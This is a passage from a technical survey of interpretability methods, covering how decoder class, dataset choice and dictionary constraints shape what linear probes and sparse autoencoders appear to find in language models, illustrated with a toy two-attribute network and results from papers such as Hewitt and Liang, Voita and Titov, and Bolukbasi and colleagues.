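The toy network shows how much the decoder class can matter. Its activation is $h = (a, b)$, with four equally likely inputs. Suppose the target $Y$ is the exclusive-or, "$a$ or $b$ but not both". Then $Y$ is true for French statements and for questions in other languages.

| $h$ | $Y$ | Linear threshold: is $a + b > \tfrac12$? | $a + b - 2ab$ |
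|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

The target is true for half of the inputs, so $H(Y)$ is 1 bit. The activation completely determines the target, so the mutual information is also 1 bit.

A linear logistic probe computes a score $s = w_1 a + w_2 b + c$ and turns it into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For any weights, the two inputs with $Y=0$ and the two with $Y=1$ have the same average score, $\tfrac12(w_1 + w_2) + c$. The loss is a convex function of the score, so the probe never does worse by giving all four inputs this average. Every input then gets the same probability, and the best choice is one half, which gives a loss of 1 bit. The linear class therefore gains $1 - 1 = 0$ bits. In the formula above, the probe error is 1 bit and cancels the mutual information.

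Yet the linear threshold in the table is right on three of the four inputs, an accuracy of 75 per cent. The two results don't conflict, because accuracy doesn't depend on how confident a wrong answer is. A logistic probe with the same boundary, for example $s = 2(a+b) - 1$, has a loss of 0.45 bits on each of the three inputs it gets right and 4.40 bits on the one it gets wrong. Its average loss of 1.44 bits is worse than guessing. The best linear $R^2$ is also zero, since $Y$ is uncorrelated with both $a$ and $b$. So whether a linear probe reads anything about the exclusive-or depends on the score as well as the decoder class.

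If the probe also receives the product $ab$ as an input, the score $k(a + b - 2ab - \tfrac12)$ has the correct sign on all four input pairs, because $Y = a + b - 2ab$. Its loss approaches zero as $k$ grows, so the gain is the full 1 bit.

The network is the same in both cases, and the perfect result is little evidence of what it computes. With $a$, $b$, $ab$ and a constant, a probe can fit all 16 ways of labelling the four inputs, so success shows only that the activation differs for each input. A linear threshold fits 14 of the 16, all but the exclusive-or and its negation, which is hardly more selective. Real experiments are more informative because they have many more inputs than the probe has weights, so a linear probe can easily fail.

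### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often compare a layer with a baseline, such as a vector for the word alone, by subtracting the baseline probe's score from the layer probe's score. This can hide what the layer contributes. Suppose the target is the pair $(a,b)$, which has 2 bits of entropy. If the baseline contains only $a$ and the layer contains only $b$, a linear probe gains 1 bit from either, so the difference is zero.

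In conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues train one probe on the baseline $B$ joined to the activation and another on $B$ joined to zeros. The difference estimates

$$I_{\mathcal V}(h \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, h),$$

which is 1 bit in the example. The choice of class still matters, though. If the target is the exclusive-or and the baseline is $a$, adding $b$ gains a linear probe nothing, even though $b$ settles the answer.

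Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo, an earlier language model with two layers above its basic word vectors. For part-of-speech tags, simple subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the second layer's apparent disadvantage under subtraction came from losing information that the word vector already supplied.

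A gain also needs an upper reference point. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compares each $R^2$ with a floor, the score that simple inputs already reach, and a ceiling, the highest score that the full input allows. In one experiment he trained transformers to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. A probe for the studies' total statistical weight scored 0.64, with a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.82, so it recovered about 78 per cent of the available range. On other data the score fell to 0.40 and the ceiling to 0.47, and the probe recovered 82 per cent of the range.

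### Random labels and selectivity

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) try to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. For part-of-speech tagging, they assign each distinct word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so "run" might always be tagged as an adjective. The trained network can't have learned these tags, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

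| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger network gains 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 on the random ones. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore weaker evidence that the tags were easy to find. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. With a linear probe, ELMo's first layer beat the second on accuracy, 97.2 to 96.6 per cent, but the second was more selective, 31.4 to 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word's identity easier to access, which helps a probe memorise.

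Pimentel and colleagues object to penalising probes for memorising. People who know a language have memorised a great deal about its words, and choosing probes for high selectivity favours those that memorise badly.

The suggestion about word identity points to another problem. If random labels isolate the probe's contribution, accuracy on them shouldn't depend on the network. *Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) tested this by comparing GPT-2, a language model, with a copy whose weights were reset to random values. It used two ordinary probes as well as prompting, which trains a set of vectors placed before the input and takes the answer from the model's own output.

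| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 89.56% | 48.75% | 35.76% |
| Probe with hidden layers | 94.01% | 69.58% | 45.71% |
| Prompting | 94.28% | 74.48% | 7.66% |

Accuracy on the random tags fell sharply for every method, so this accuracy depends on the network too. Prompting also has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points against 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the untrained network, prompting got only 13 per cent of the real tags right, about as many as it would by always answering with the most common tag. A low selectivity therefore doesn't prove that a method's accuracy comes from the method rather than the network, which may make words easy to recognise.

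### Counting the effort of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. The sender may use a probe to compress the labels, but the message must also convey the probe, directly or indirectly, so the message is shorter when a simple rule can predict the labels from the activations.

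One version sends the probe explicitly. The two sides agree beforehand on a distribution $\alpha$ over probe weights, and training produces a more specific distribution $\beta$. The length of the message is

$$L_{\text{var}} = \mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) - \mathbb E_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid h_i).$$

The first term is the description length of the probe, which grows as $\beta$ moves away from $\alpha$. The second is the description length of the labels given the probe.

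The other version never sends the probe. The sender transmits a small first block of labels without compression. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use it to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. With $K$ possible labels and blocks ending at $t_1, \dots, t_S$, the total is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

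A probe that learns from few examples starts saving bits early.

Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has low selectivity. On ELMo's first layer, the probe reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on the real tags and 91.9 on the random ones. The explicit code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, and the online code took 96 and 515. The accuracies differ by less than six points, but the codes for the random tags are more than five times as long. With the basic word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3 per cent) than on the real ones (93.7), but the real tags still had the shorter code, 163 kilobits against 267.

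Voita and Titov also report that code lengths stayed stable across ten probe settings, while accuracies did not. But Hewitt and colleagues point out that the analyst still has to choose a family of probes with this method, and that the complexity penalty plays a similar role to $\mathcal V$. The objection by Li and colleagues also still applies when the analyst uses random tags as the comparison.

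### Classes that survive a change of coordinates

These methods compare decoder classes after running them. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) instead try to derive acceptable classes from a principle. Replacing a language model's final activation $h$ with $Ah$, for an invertible matrix $A$, and its output matrix $W_U$ with $W_U A^{-1}$ leaves every token score unchanged. Lee and Kondor prove the converse under mild conditions. If two networks have final activations of the same dimension and identical scores on every input, their final activations differ only by an affine map, $h' = Ah + t$, where $A$ is invertible and the constant shift $t$ is zero unless the last step includes one.

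They argue that a decoder class shouldn't depend on which of these equivalent coordinate systems a network uses. If the class contains a function $f(h)$, it should also contain $f(Ah + t)$ for every invertible $A$ and every $t$.

The probe that solved the exclusive-or fails this requirement. If we re-coordinate the toy network as $h' = (a+b,\; a-b)$ and again give a linear probe the product of the two entries, that product is $a^2 - b^2$, which equals $a - b$ because both attributes are 0 or 1. But $a - b$ is already the second entry, so the probe gains 0 bits where it previously gained 1. A probe with all the quadratic terms also has the square of the first entry, $(a+b)^2 = a + b + 2ab$, from which it can recover $ab$, so it gains 1 bit in either coordinate system.

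Lee and Kondor's main theorem generalises this. Suppose a class of continuous functions is a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning all weighted sums of some finite list of functions, and is unchanged by affine maps of the input. Then it consists of either all polynomials up to some fixed degree or only the zero function. Linear probes with a constant term are the degree 1 case. In one dimension, a sine wave shows why other functions are excluded. A finite list can handle its shifts, since $\sin(x+t)$ is a weighted sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$, but stretching the axis produces $\sin 2x$, $\sin 3x$ and so on, and no finite list can generate them all.

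Small neural networks don't fit the theorem because they don't form a linear space. The sum of two networks with one hidden layer of the same fixed width generally needs twice that width. These networks do satisfy the symmetry condition, since they can absorb any affine change into their first-layer weights. A researcher who doesn't require a linear space could therefore keep neural probes and still respect the symmetry.

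The experiments agree with the theory. Lee and Kondor embedded two binary attributes in 64 dimensions and trained probes to tell whether they were equal. Linear probes scored 50.1 per cent and quadratic probes 100. A linear threshold could have reached 75 per cent, as in the toy network, but standard fitting isn't designed to find it. On tasks that require degree $N$, for $N$ from 2 to 8, probes of degree $N-1$ performed at chance and probes of degree $N$ scored at least 98.5 per cent. In a regression task, Lee and Kondor also changed the coordinates after fitting the probes. A full quadratic probe, converted to the new coordinates by formula, gave the same predictions up to rounding error. A sparse probe restricted to the same 50 terms fell to an $R^2$ of $-18.3$, far worse than always predicting the average.

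They then turned to Pythia, a family of small language models, and tried to decode whether a subject and a verb agree in number, meaning that both are singular or both plural. This is the opposite of an exclusive-or. They trained 30 linear probes for each word and combined the 60 scores in different ways. A linear combination reached AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.76 across three model sizes, and a probe built around a single product of two linear functions reached 0.90 to 0.96. The full quadratic class, which has 1,891 coefficients for 60 inputs, did worse than the single product, at 0.82 to 0.87, probably because it overfitted.

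These tasks need degree 2 or more by construction, so the results confirm that the hierarchy works but don't show how often networks hold properties in this form. The symmetry is also exact only at the final layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers, where researchers do much of their probing, may have different symmetries that would allow richer decoder classes.

### Equal accuracy, different directions

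Even among linear decoders, a probe's high accuracy doesn't establish which direction in the activation represents the property. In the toy network, every direction $(1, t)$ with $t$ between $-1$ and $1$ separates $a = 0$ from $a = 1$ perfectly, given a suitable threshold. These directions span 90 degrees. For $t = 0.5$, the scores are 0 and 0.5 when $a = 0$, and 1 and 1.5 when $a = 1$.

With noisier data, researchers often use the difference between the two classes' average activations as the probe direction. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) treats trained probe directions as approximately equal to this difference. The approximation is reasonable if the noise is the same in all directions and independent between them, but not in general.

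Suppose the averages of two equally common classes differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$, and that both classes have normally distributed noise with covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The direction with the highest accuracy is the covariance-corrected one, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Here

$$\Sigma^{-1}\delta = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix},$$

which points along $(1, -0.9)$. The cosine of its angle with $\delta$ is $1/\sqrt{1.81} \approx 0.74$, so the two are about 42 degrees apart. A direction $w$ has accuracy $\Phi\big(w \cdot \delta / (2\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w})\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

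| Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 0° | 69% |
| $(1, -0.9)$ | 42° | 87% |
| $(1, -1.8)$ | 61° | 69% |

The top and bottom rows have the same accuracy, although their directions are 61 degrees apart. The second entry of the activation has the same average in both classes, so by itself it doesn't indicate the property. The probe in the middle row still gives it a weight of $-0.9$, because it shares noise with the first entry and subtracting it cancels much of that noise. An analyst who read the weights as a description of the feature would wrongly conclude that the second entry represents the property's opposite.

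A change of coordinates, $h' = Ah$, leaves the covariance-corrected probe's score for every input unchanged but generally alters the mean-difference probe's scores. The corrected direction is therefore preferable for reading a property under Lee and Kondor's principle, but this doesn't show that it is better for changing the network's behaviour.

Real networks show similar gaps. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares two ways to find directions that sort a language model's failures on medical tasks into three types. One trains probes, and the other uses contrastive vectors, which researchers usually compute from differences between average activations. The probes reached 51.2 per cent accuracy and the contrastive vectors 51.5 per cent, but their directions were roughly 57 to 77 degrees apart (cosines of 0.23 to 0.54).

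### Linear and nonlinear probes in practice

The decoder class doesn't always change the conclusion. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gave models written descriptions of someone turning around in a room and probed each layer for the direction the person faced. Linear probes did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which was also trained on images, than on the text-only LLaMA2-7B-chat. In the Qwen model, accuracy rose over layers 1 to 20 and fell over layers 21 to 28.

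When Yang and colleagues switched to nonlinear probes, accuracy increased for both models, but the Qwen model stayed ahead and its accuracy rose and fell over the same layers as before. A general rise in accuracy doesn't change these conclusions, because they compare models and layers. A claim based on the level of accuracy, such as that a model barely encodes the person's direction, would depend more on the choice of probe.

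*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports cases where the decoder class does matter. The researchers tested whether increasingly flexible decoders could recover the answer from layers before the last, using 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix, succeeded in 61 cases. Adjusting the scale and offset of each entry before applying the lens added one more, and a small neural network added another five. In those six cases, a researcher who had used only the logit lens would have reported that the answer was missing. None of the decoders could recover the answer in the remaining five, though a decoder outside this set still might.

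## Dataset: which inputs the features are fitted and viewed on

An analyst fits the probe or dictionary on some inputs, looks at examples to interpret the result, and tests it on further inputs.

Each use of the dataset can introduce a different error. In the fitting data, two properties may always occur together, or an important property may hardly occur at all. The examples a researcher looks at may share a topic that has little to do with why a neuron or latent is active. If the test inputs come from the same corpus, they have the same gaps, so a good score doesn't rule out either problem.

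### Two attributes that always agree

Suppose every French sentence in the analyst's data is a question and every question is French. The toy network then produces only the activations $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, because $a = b$ on every input. A linear probe for $a$ computes $w_1 a + w_2 b$, and it fits these data perfectly whenever $w_1 + w_2 = 1$. The weights $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(3,-2)$ all meet this condition, so the analyst cannot tell from the data which weights are correct.

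The fitting procedure has to break the tie, and a common choice is the solution with the smallest norm. Substituting $w_2 = 1 - w_1$ gives

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 2w_1^2 - 2w_1 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $w_1 = \tfrac12$, so the weights are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. On a French statement, $(1,0)$, the probe outputs 0.5, exactly halfway between "French" and "not French". A probe for $b$ gets the same weights, so the same direction could carry either name. Setting aside a random part of the data for testing doesn't help, because $a = b$ there too and the probe still scores perfectly.

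Without noise, a single French statement in the fitting data would force $w_1 = 1$. But most probes penalise large weights, so a few exceptions have less effect. Suppose $a$ and $b$ differ on 2 per cent of inputs, half of them French statements and half questions in other languages. If the probe has a constant term and minimises the mean squared error plus $0.01(w_1^2 + w_2^2)$, the best weights are $(0.74, 0.24)$. The probe then outputs 0.75 for a French statement and 0.25 for a question in another language, so it gets both right at a threshold of 0.5 but still relies partly on $b$.

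An SAE has a similar problem when $a = b$. A single dictionary direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, reconstructs every activation using one latent with a value of at most $\sqrt2$. Separate directions for $a$ and $b$ would need two active latents with values summing to up to 2, so the sparsity penalty favours the merged direction. On the unseen input $(1,0)$, the closest reconstruction that direction can give is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

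### Rare concepts and the refusal direction

A dictionary has a limited number of latents, so it can't represent every property in the data. Suppose a direction occurs with strength $s$ on a fraction $p$ of the training inputs, and no other latent covers it. Giving it a latent lowers the average squared error by at most $ps^2$. This limit is 0.004 for a direction of strength 2 that occurs once in 1,000 inputs, and 0.01 for a direction of strength 1 that occurs once in 100. In a corpus where the stronger direction occurs once in 50 inputs, its limit rises to 0.08, so giving it a latent can lower the error more than giving one to the weaker direction.

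In 2024, researchers found what looks like a case of this in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model. They trained two SAEs on the same layer, each with 32,768 latents and 400 million tokens of training data. They trained one on the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and the other on conversations between people and chatbots. They then tried to rebuild the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its average activations on harmful and on harmless instructions.

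The SAE trained on conversations reconstructed this direction more accurately and with far fewer latents. The SAE trained on the Pile needed more than 32 latents to do better than a single latent from the conversation SAE. The researchers suspected that harmful instructions are too rare in the Pile for the SAE to learn a dedicated latent for them. They trained only one SAE per dataset on this model, so they couldn't measure how much the result varies between seeds.

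Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. They trained SAEs on general text with six base models, which have learned only to continue text, and then applied the SAEs to the chat models made by training those base models further. The variance that the SAEs failed to reconstruct rose by about 5 per cent when the input changed from general text to conversations, and by another 2 to 3 per cent when the base model was replaced with the chat model. Reconstruction worsened very little for the Qwen2.5 models, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to conversations in those models' original training data.

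They explain the small loss by feature drift, meaning that further training mostly changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. To test this, they selected the 13 to 17 per cent of tokens on which the base and chat activations differed clearly. The squared error between the SAE's reconstruction and the chat activation was 0.3 to 0.7 times that between the base and chat activations. Yet the latents active in the two models overlapped little, with an intersection over union of 0.1 to 0.5. Some change in the latents is unsurprising because the tokens were selected for their different activations, but the accurate reconstruction suggests that the old dictionary still applies.

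Both results can be true because a reconstruction score averages over everything in an activation, so a direction that matters on few inputs contributes little to it. In the Qwen experiment, too, the SAE trained on the Pile explained 75 per cent of the variance on conversations, against 81 per cent for the SAE trained on conversations, a modest gap compared with the difference on the refusal direction.

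Galichin and colleagues also had difficulty rebuilding a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. The best combination of the 64 latents whose activity rose most on harmful instructions had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with that direction. A dictionary trained on general text can therefore rebuild conversations well overall without describing refusal compactly.

The Qwen researchers also trained SAEs on the base version of their model. An SAE trained on the base model's activations for conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model's activations for the Pile. The choice of text mattered more here than the choice of model, which fits the idea that the base model already had most of the necessary features.

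### The dataset compared with other training choices

One researcher trained 73 SAEs on GPT-2 small to compare how much the dataset and other choices affect the features. For pairs of SAEs on the same layer, he measured the share of dictionary directions in one that had a close match in the other.

| What differed between the two SAEs | Share of directions with a close match |
|---|---|
| Training text | 6–29% |
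| Number of active latents allowed | 33–56% |
| SAE architecture | 43–60% |
| Seed, with 12,288 latents | 55–56% |
| Dictionary size, smaller matched to larger | 73–89% |
| Dictionary size, larger matched to smaller | 22–47% |

He concluded that the dataset has the strongest influence. Among pairs of corpora, the match was lowest between simple children's stories and a broad web corpus. It was highest between two broad corpora, but still below every figure for sparsity, architecture or seed. The values for dictionary size are low partly because at most a quarter of 12,288 directions can have separate partners among 3,072. The study covers only one small model.

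The researcher found that these SAEs still reconstructed activations from one another's corpora reasonably well. Different sets of directions can therefore describe much the same activations, so an SAE that reconstructs activations on new text well may not have the features that training on that text would have produced.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suggest in *FaithfulSAE* that some unreliable features come from text the model never learned to handle. They propose training each SAE on text the model generates itself. The model receives only the marker that opens a document and samples one token at a time, generating about 100 million tokens in most cases.

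To measure stability, they trained SAEs with two seeds on each dataset, paired the directions in the two dictionaries, and counted the pairs with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On Pythia 2.8B, 29 per cent of directions had such a match with self-generated text, compared with 13 to 22 per cent for three instruction datasets. On Pythia 1.4B, two of the instruction datasets did practically as well as the generated text, at 71 per cent.

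Cho and colleagues found that features fitted on self-generated text were generally no more stable than features fitted on web text. In four of the five models they used for this comparison, both web corpora gave a higher share of matching directions than self-generated text did. They suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

The proposal did better on other measures. SAEs trained on generated text gave better probing results than those trained on web text in 12 of 18 cases. In five of seven models, they also had fewer "fake features", which are latents active on more than 10 per cent of random token sequences. But a model may well represent that its input is gibberish, so such a latent isn't necessarily an artefact.

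Self-generated text also has gaps. Only 0.4 per cent of the tokens in Gemma 2B's vocabulary appeared as the first token of its samples. A chat model also has to read requests it would rarely write unprompted, so the features it needs for them may be rare in the text it generates.

### What one corpus shows about a neuron

The same unit can appear to mean different things depending on which examples the analyst looks at. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) listed the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date and described events. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

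They then showed annotators sets of ten sentences from four corpora. Some sets contained the top sentences for a neuron, some the top sentences for a random direction in activation space, and some random sentences. The annotators did not know which kind they were looking at. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the random ones. Neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each across the corpora. A random direction is unlikely to represent one simple concept, so a clear pattern in a direction's top examples is weak evidence that the direction represents one.

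Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the layout of BERT's activations. Activations from the four corpora lie in different regions, so a linear classifier can tell the corpora apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along a direction are therefore often neighbours and share a topic, even if the direction is not generally related to that topic. Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One saw an average of 0.56 per set, and another saw 1.6.

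The same thing can happen in the toy network with a unit that computes $a + b$. Its top examples are all French in a corpus of statements, and all questions in a corpus without French. The labels "French" and "question" each fit one corpus, but neither describes the unit.

Some directions did have a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs in a single corpus and for 1.9 per cent in all four. If the corpora were independent, the figure for all four would be about 0.5 per cent, so some of these relationships probably extend beyond one corpus.

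They recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows this advice by drawing each set of top examples from at least two of the Pile's component collections. It acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text. Image networks have a similar problem, since switching concept datasets changed the labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues assigned to neurons. Scoring a label on the same corpus used to create it can also make the label look more general than it is.

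### Testing probes on a new corpus

Recent studies have tested probes on corpora they were not fitted on. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict language learners' proficiency from their essays. They used nine corpora in seven languages. They measured agreement with the official levels by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and penalises large errors more than small ones.

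The probes' average kappa was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same mixture as the training essays. It fell by about 35 per cent, to 0.379, when the researchers held out an entire corpus for testing. A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length fell less, from 0.446 to 0.336, so the probes' lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

The baseline didn't use the activations, so the drop in its performance suggests that part of the problem comes from the corpora, which differ in topics, raters and the mix of levels. Five of the nine corpora were also the only ones in their language, so holding out one of them removed the language as well. The result is strong evidence against relying on these probes for new essays, but it doesn't isolate why they fail.

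Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, separated some of these causes. They trained linear probes on four language models to classify answers to medical exam questions as correct or incorrect. The average AUROC was 0.775 on held-out questions from MedQA, the probes' training corpus. They then changed one aspect of the questions at a time.

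| Change from the training questions | Average drop in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Other medical specialties | 0.03 |
| Other writing styles, such as clinical notes | 0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam corpus | 0.12 |
| MedMCQA, another exam corpus | 0.21 |

Widening the training data to a mixture of writing styles recovered 0.06 of AUROC on the unfamiliar styles. The larger drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Mishra and colleagues rewrote 100 of its questions in MedQA's format without changing the answers, and the AUROC barely changed (0.559 against 0.561). They also argue that differences in style and specialty together are too small to account for the drop.

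After ruling out other explanations, the researchers suspect the cause is how MedMCQA's wrong answers were written. A probe might learn what makes a wrong answer look wrong in one exam, and this might not carry over to another. But they did not vary the wrong answers directly, and another possible explanation is that the models know fewer of MedMCQA's answers.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied whether Gemma 2 represents a question as answerable. They chose SAE latents and trained linear probes using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset that pairs each question with a passage that may or may not contain the answer. On new SQuAD questions, the linear probes reached about 90 per cent accuracy and the best single latents about 80 per cent.

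The drop varied across the other datasets. In the later of the two layers studied, some of these latents matched the linear probe on another set of passage questions but did poorly on yes/no questions. The linear probe did poorly on questions about the ages of celebrities and invented people. Both did well on a set of equations, only some of which could be solved from the values given. Rewording the SQuAD prompt made little difference, so testing only reworded prompts would have missed these failures.

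Heindrich and colleagues also searched for SAE latents on each dataset separately, and each time found some with over 80 per cent accuracy. But in the earlier layer, the latents that worked for yes/no questions, equations and celebrities were different from the ones they had found with SQuAD. A poor result on a new dataset can therefore come from how the analyst selected a latent, even if the SAE contains a suitable one.

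### When a change is an error

A feature that works on only one corpus may still be real. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, whose direction has the same meaning everywhere, from dataset-level concepts, whose direction has a meaning only in the region where one corpus lies. If a direction tracks proficiency in a particular set of Estonian essays but fails on Portuguese essays, an analyst can still claim that it tracks proficiency in the Estonian set, but the failure counts against a claim that the model has a general representation of proficiency.

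Suppose a second small network represents French questions as $(1,0)$, English questions as $(0,1)$ and all statements as $(0,0)$. A smallest-norm probe for questions fitted on French text has weights $(1,0)$ and misses every English question. The probe correctly describes how this network represents French questions, but it would be wrong to call its direction a general feature for questions.

Testing in both directions can help to tell such a case from the one where $a = b$. In the original toy network, a probe for $a$ fitted on all four inputs also works on the corpus where $a = b$, but a probe fitted on that corpus gives 0.5 on a French statement, so the failure goes only one way. In the second network, a probe fitted on French text fails on English text, and vice versa.

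Poor transfer in both directions suggests domain-specific features only if neither corpus has misleading correlations of its own. Mishra and colleagues found that a probe trained on MedMCQA reached just 0.607 on MedQA, so transfer was poor both ways. The models may represent correctness differently for the two exams, or each probe may have learned patterns in how its exam's wrong answers are written.

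Training one probe on both corpora doesn't settle the question either. In the second network, a probe with weights $(1,1)$ identifies questions in both languages perfectly by adding two language-specific features together, although no single feature responds to questions in both.

Sometimes one label covers different properties. A SQuAD question is unanswerable because the passage lacks the answer, while a question about an invented person's age is unanswerable because the model has never learned about that person. Gemma 2 might represent these properties separately, which would explain poor transfer even if the data had no errors. A researcher could test this by writing passages that state or omit a person's age, for both famous and invented people, and checking whether the same direction responds to both kinds of missing information.

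## Decomposition: how a dictionary's constraints and size set its features

An SAE's sparsity rule and dictionary size affect which directions it learns, even when the network and dataset stay the same. In the previous section, an SAE merged $a$ and $b$ into one direction because they always had the same value in its training data. Training can push a larger SAE toward the same merged direction even when all four combinations of their values are equally common.

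### A latent for the conjunction

A dictionary with the directions $(1,0)$ for $a$ and $(0,1)$ for $b$ can rebuild every activation of the toy network exactly. If we add a third direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, the dictionary can also rebuild $(1,1)$ from that direction alone, with a coefficient of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$.

| $h$ | Two directions: sum of coefficients | Active latents | Three directions: sum of coefficients | Active latents |
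|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(0,1)$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 0.854 | 0.75 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so only the sparsity penalty can separate them, and it is lower with the third direction. An ordinary SAE can compute the required coefficients as

$$z_a = \sigma(a - b), \qquad z_b = \sigma(b - a), \qquad z_{ab} = \sqrt2\,\sigma(a + b - 1),$$

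where $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers by zero. The latent $z_a$ still has the dictionary direction for "French", but it is now active only on French statements. An analyst who used it to detect French would miss every French question, although the network represents French exactly as before.

The extra direction lowers the average sum by $2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.59$ times the frequency of $(1,1)$. If $a$ and $b$ each occurred independently on 1 per cent of inputs, the reduction would be about 0.00006. In a small dictionary, the latent would usually be more useful for representing something else, though this might not be true in a very large one.

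### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, one latent in a small dictionary corresponds to several narrower latents in a larger one. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

Absorption is harder to notice because a general latent keeps its apparent meaning but develops exceptions. Suppose a layer represents "starts with L" as $(1,0)$ and adds $(0,1)$ when the word is "lion". The activation for "lion" is then $(1,1)$, and $(0,1)$ never occurs alone. The SAE can replace the direction $(0,1)$ with $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which lowers the L1 penalty on "lion" from 2 to 1.41 without using an extra latent. The "lion" latent has then absorbed the "starts with L" feature, so the "starts with L" latent is active on other L words but not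 on "lion".

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for both effects in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models. They trained classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from only $k$ latents and scored them by F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases detected. If increasing $k$ by one raises F1 by more than a set threshold, they count the feature as split. In the toy network, the latent for $a$ alone detects half of the French inputs, for an F1 of 0.67, and adding the conjunction latent raises F1 to 1.

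Chanin and colleagues found such a jump between one latent and two for the letter L, but hardly any change for N. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs, and absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in sparser ones.

These effects can make latents less reliable for detecting or editing a property. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that an inactive latent doesn't show that the information is missing. Removing only one of several split latents can also make a feature's effect look smaller than it is, and removing an absorbing latent can change more than one property.

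### What a larger dictionary adds

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a large enough dictionary would give a unique and complete list of features that can't be broken down further. It uses eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

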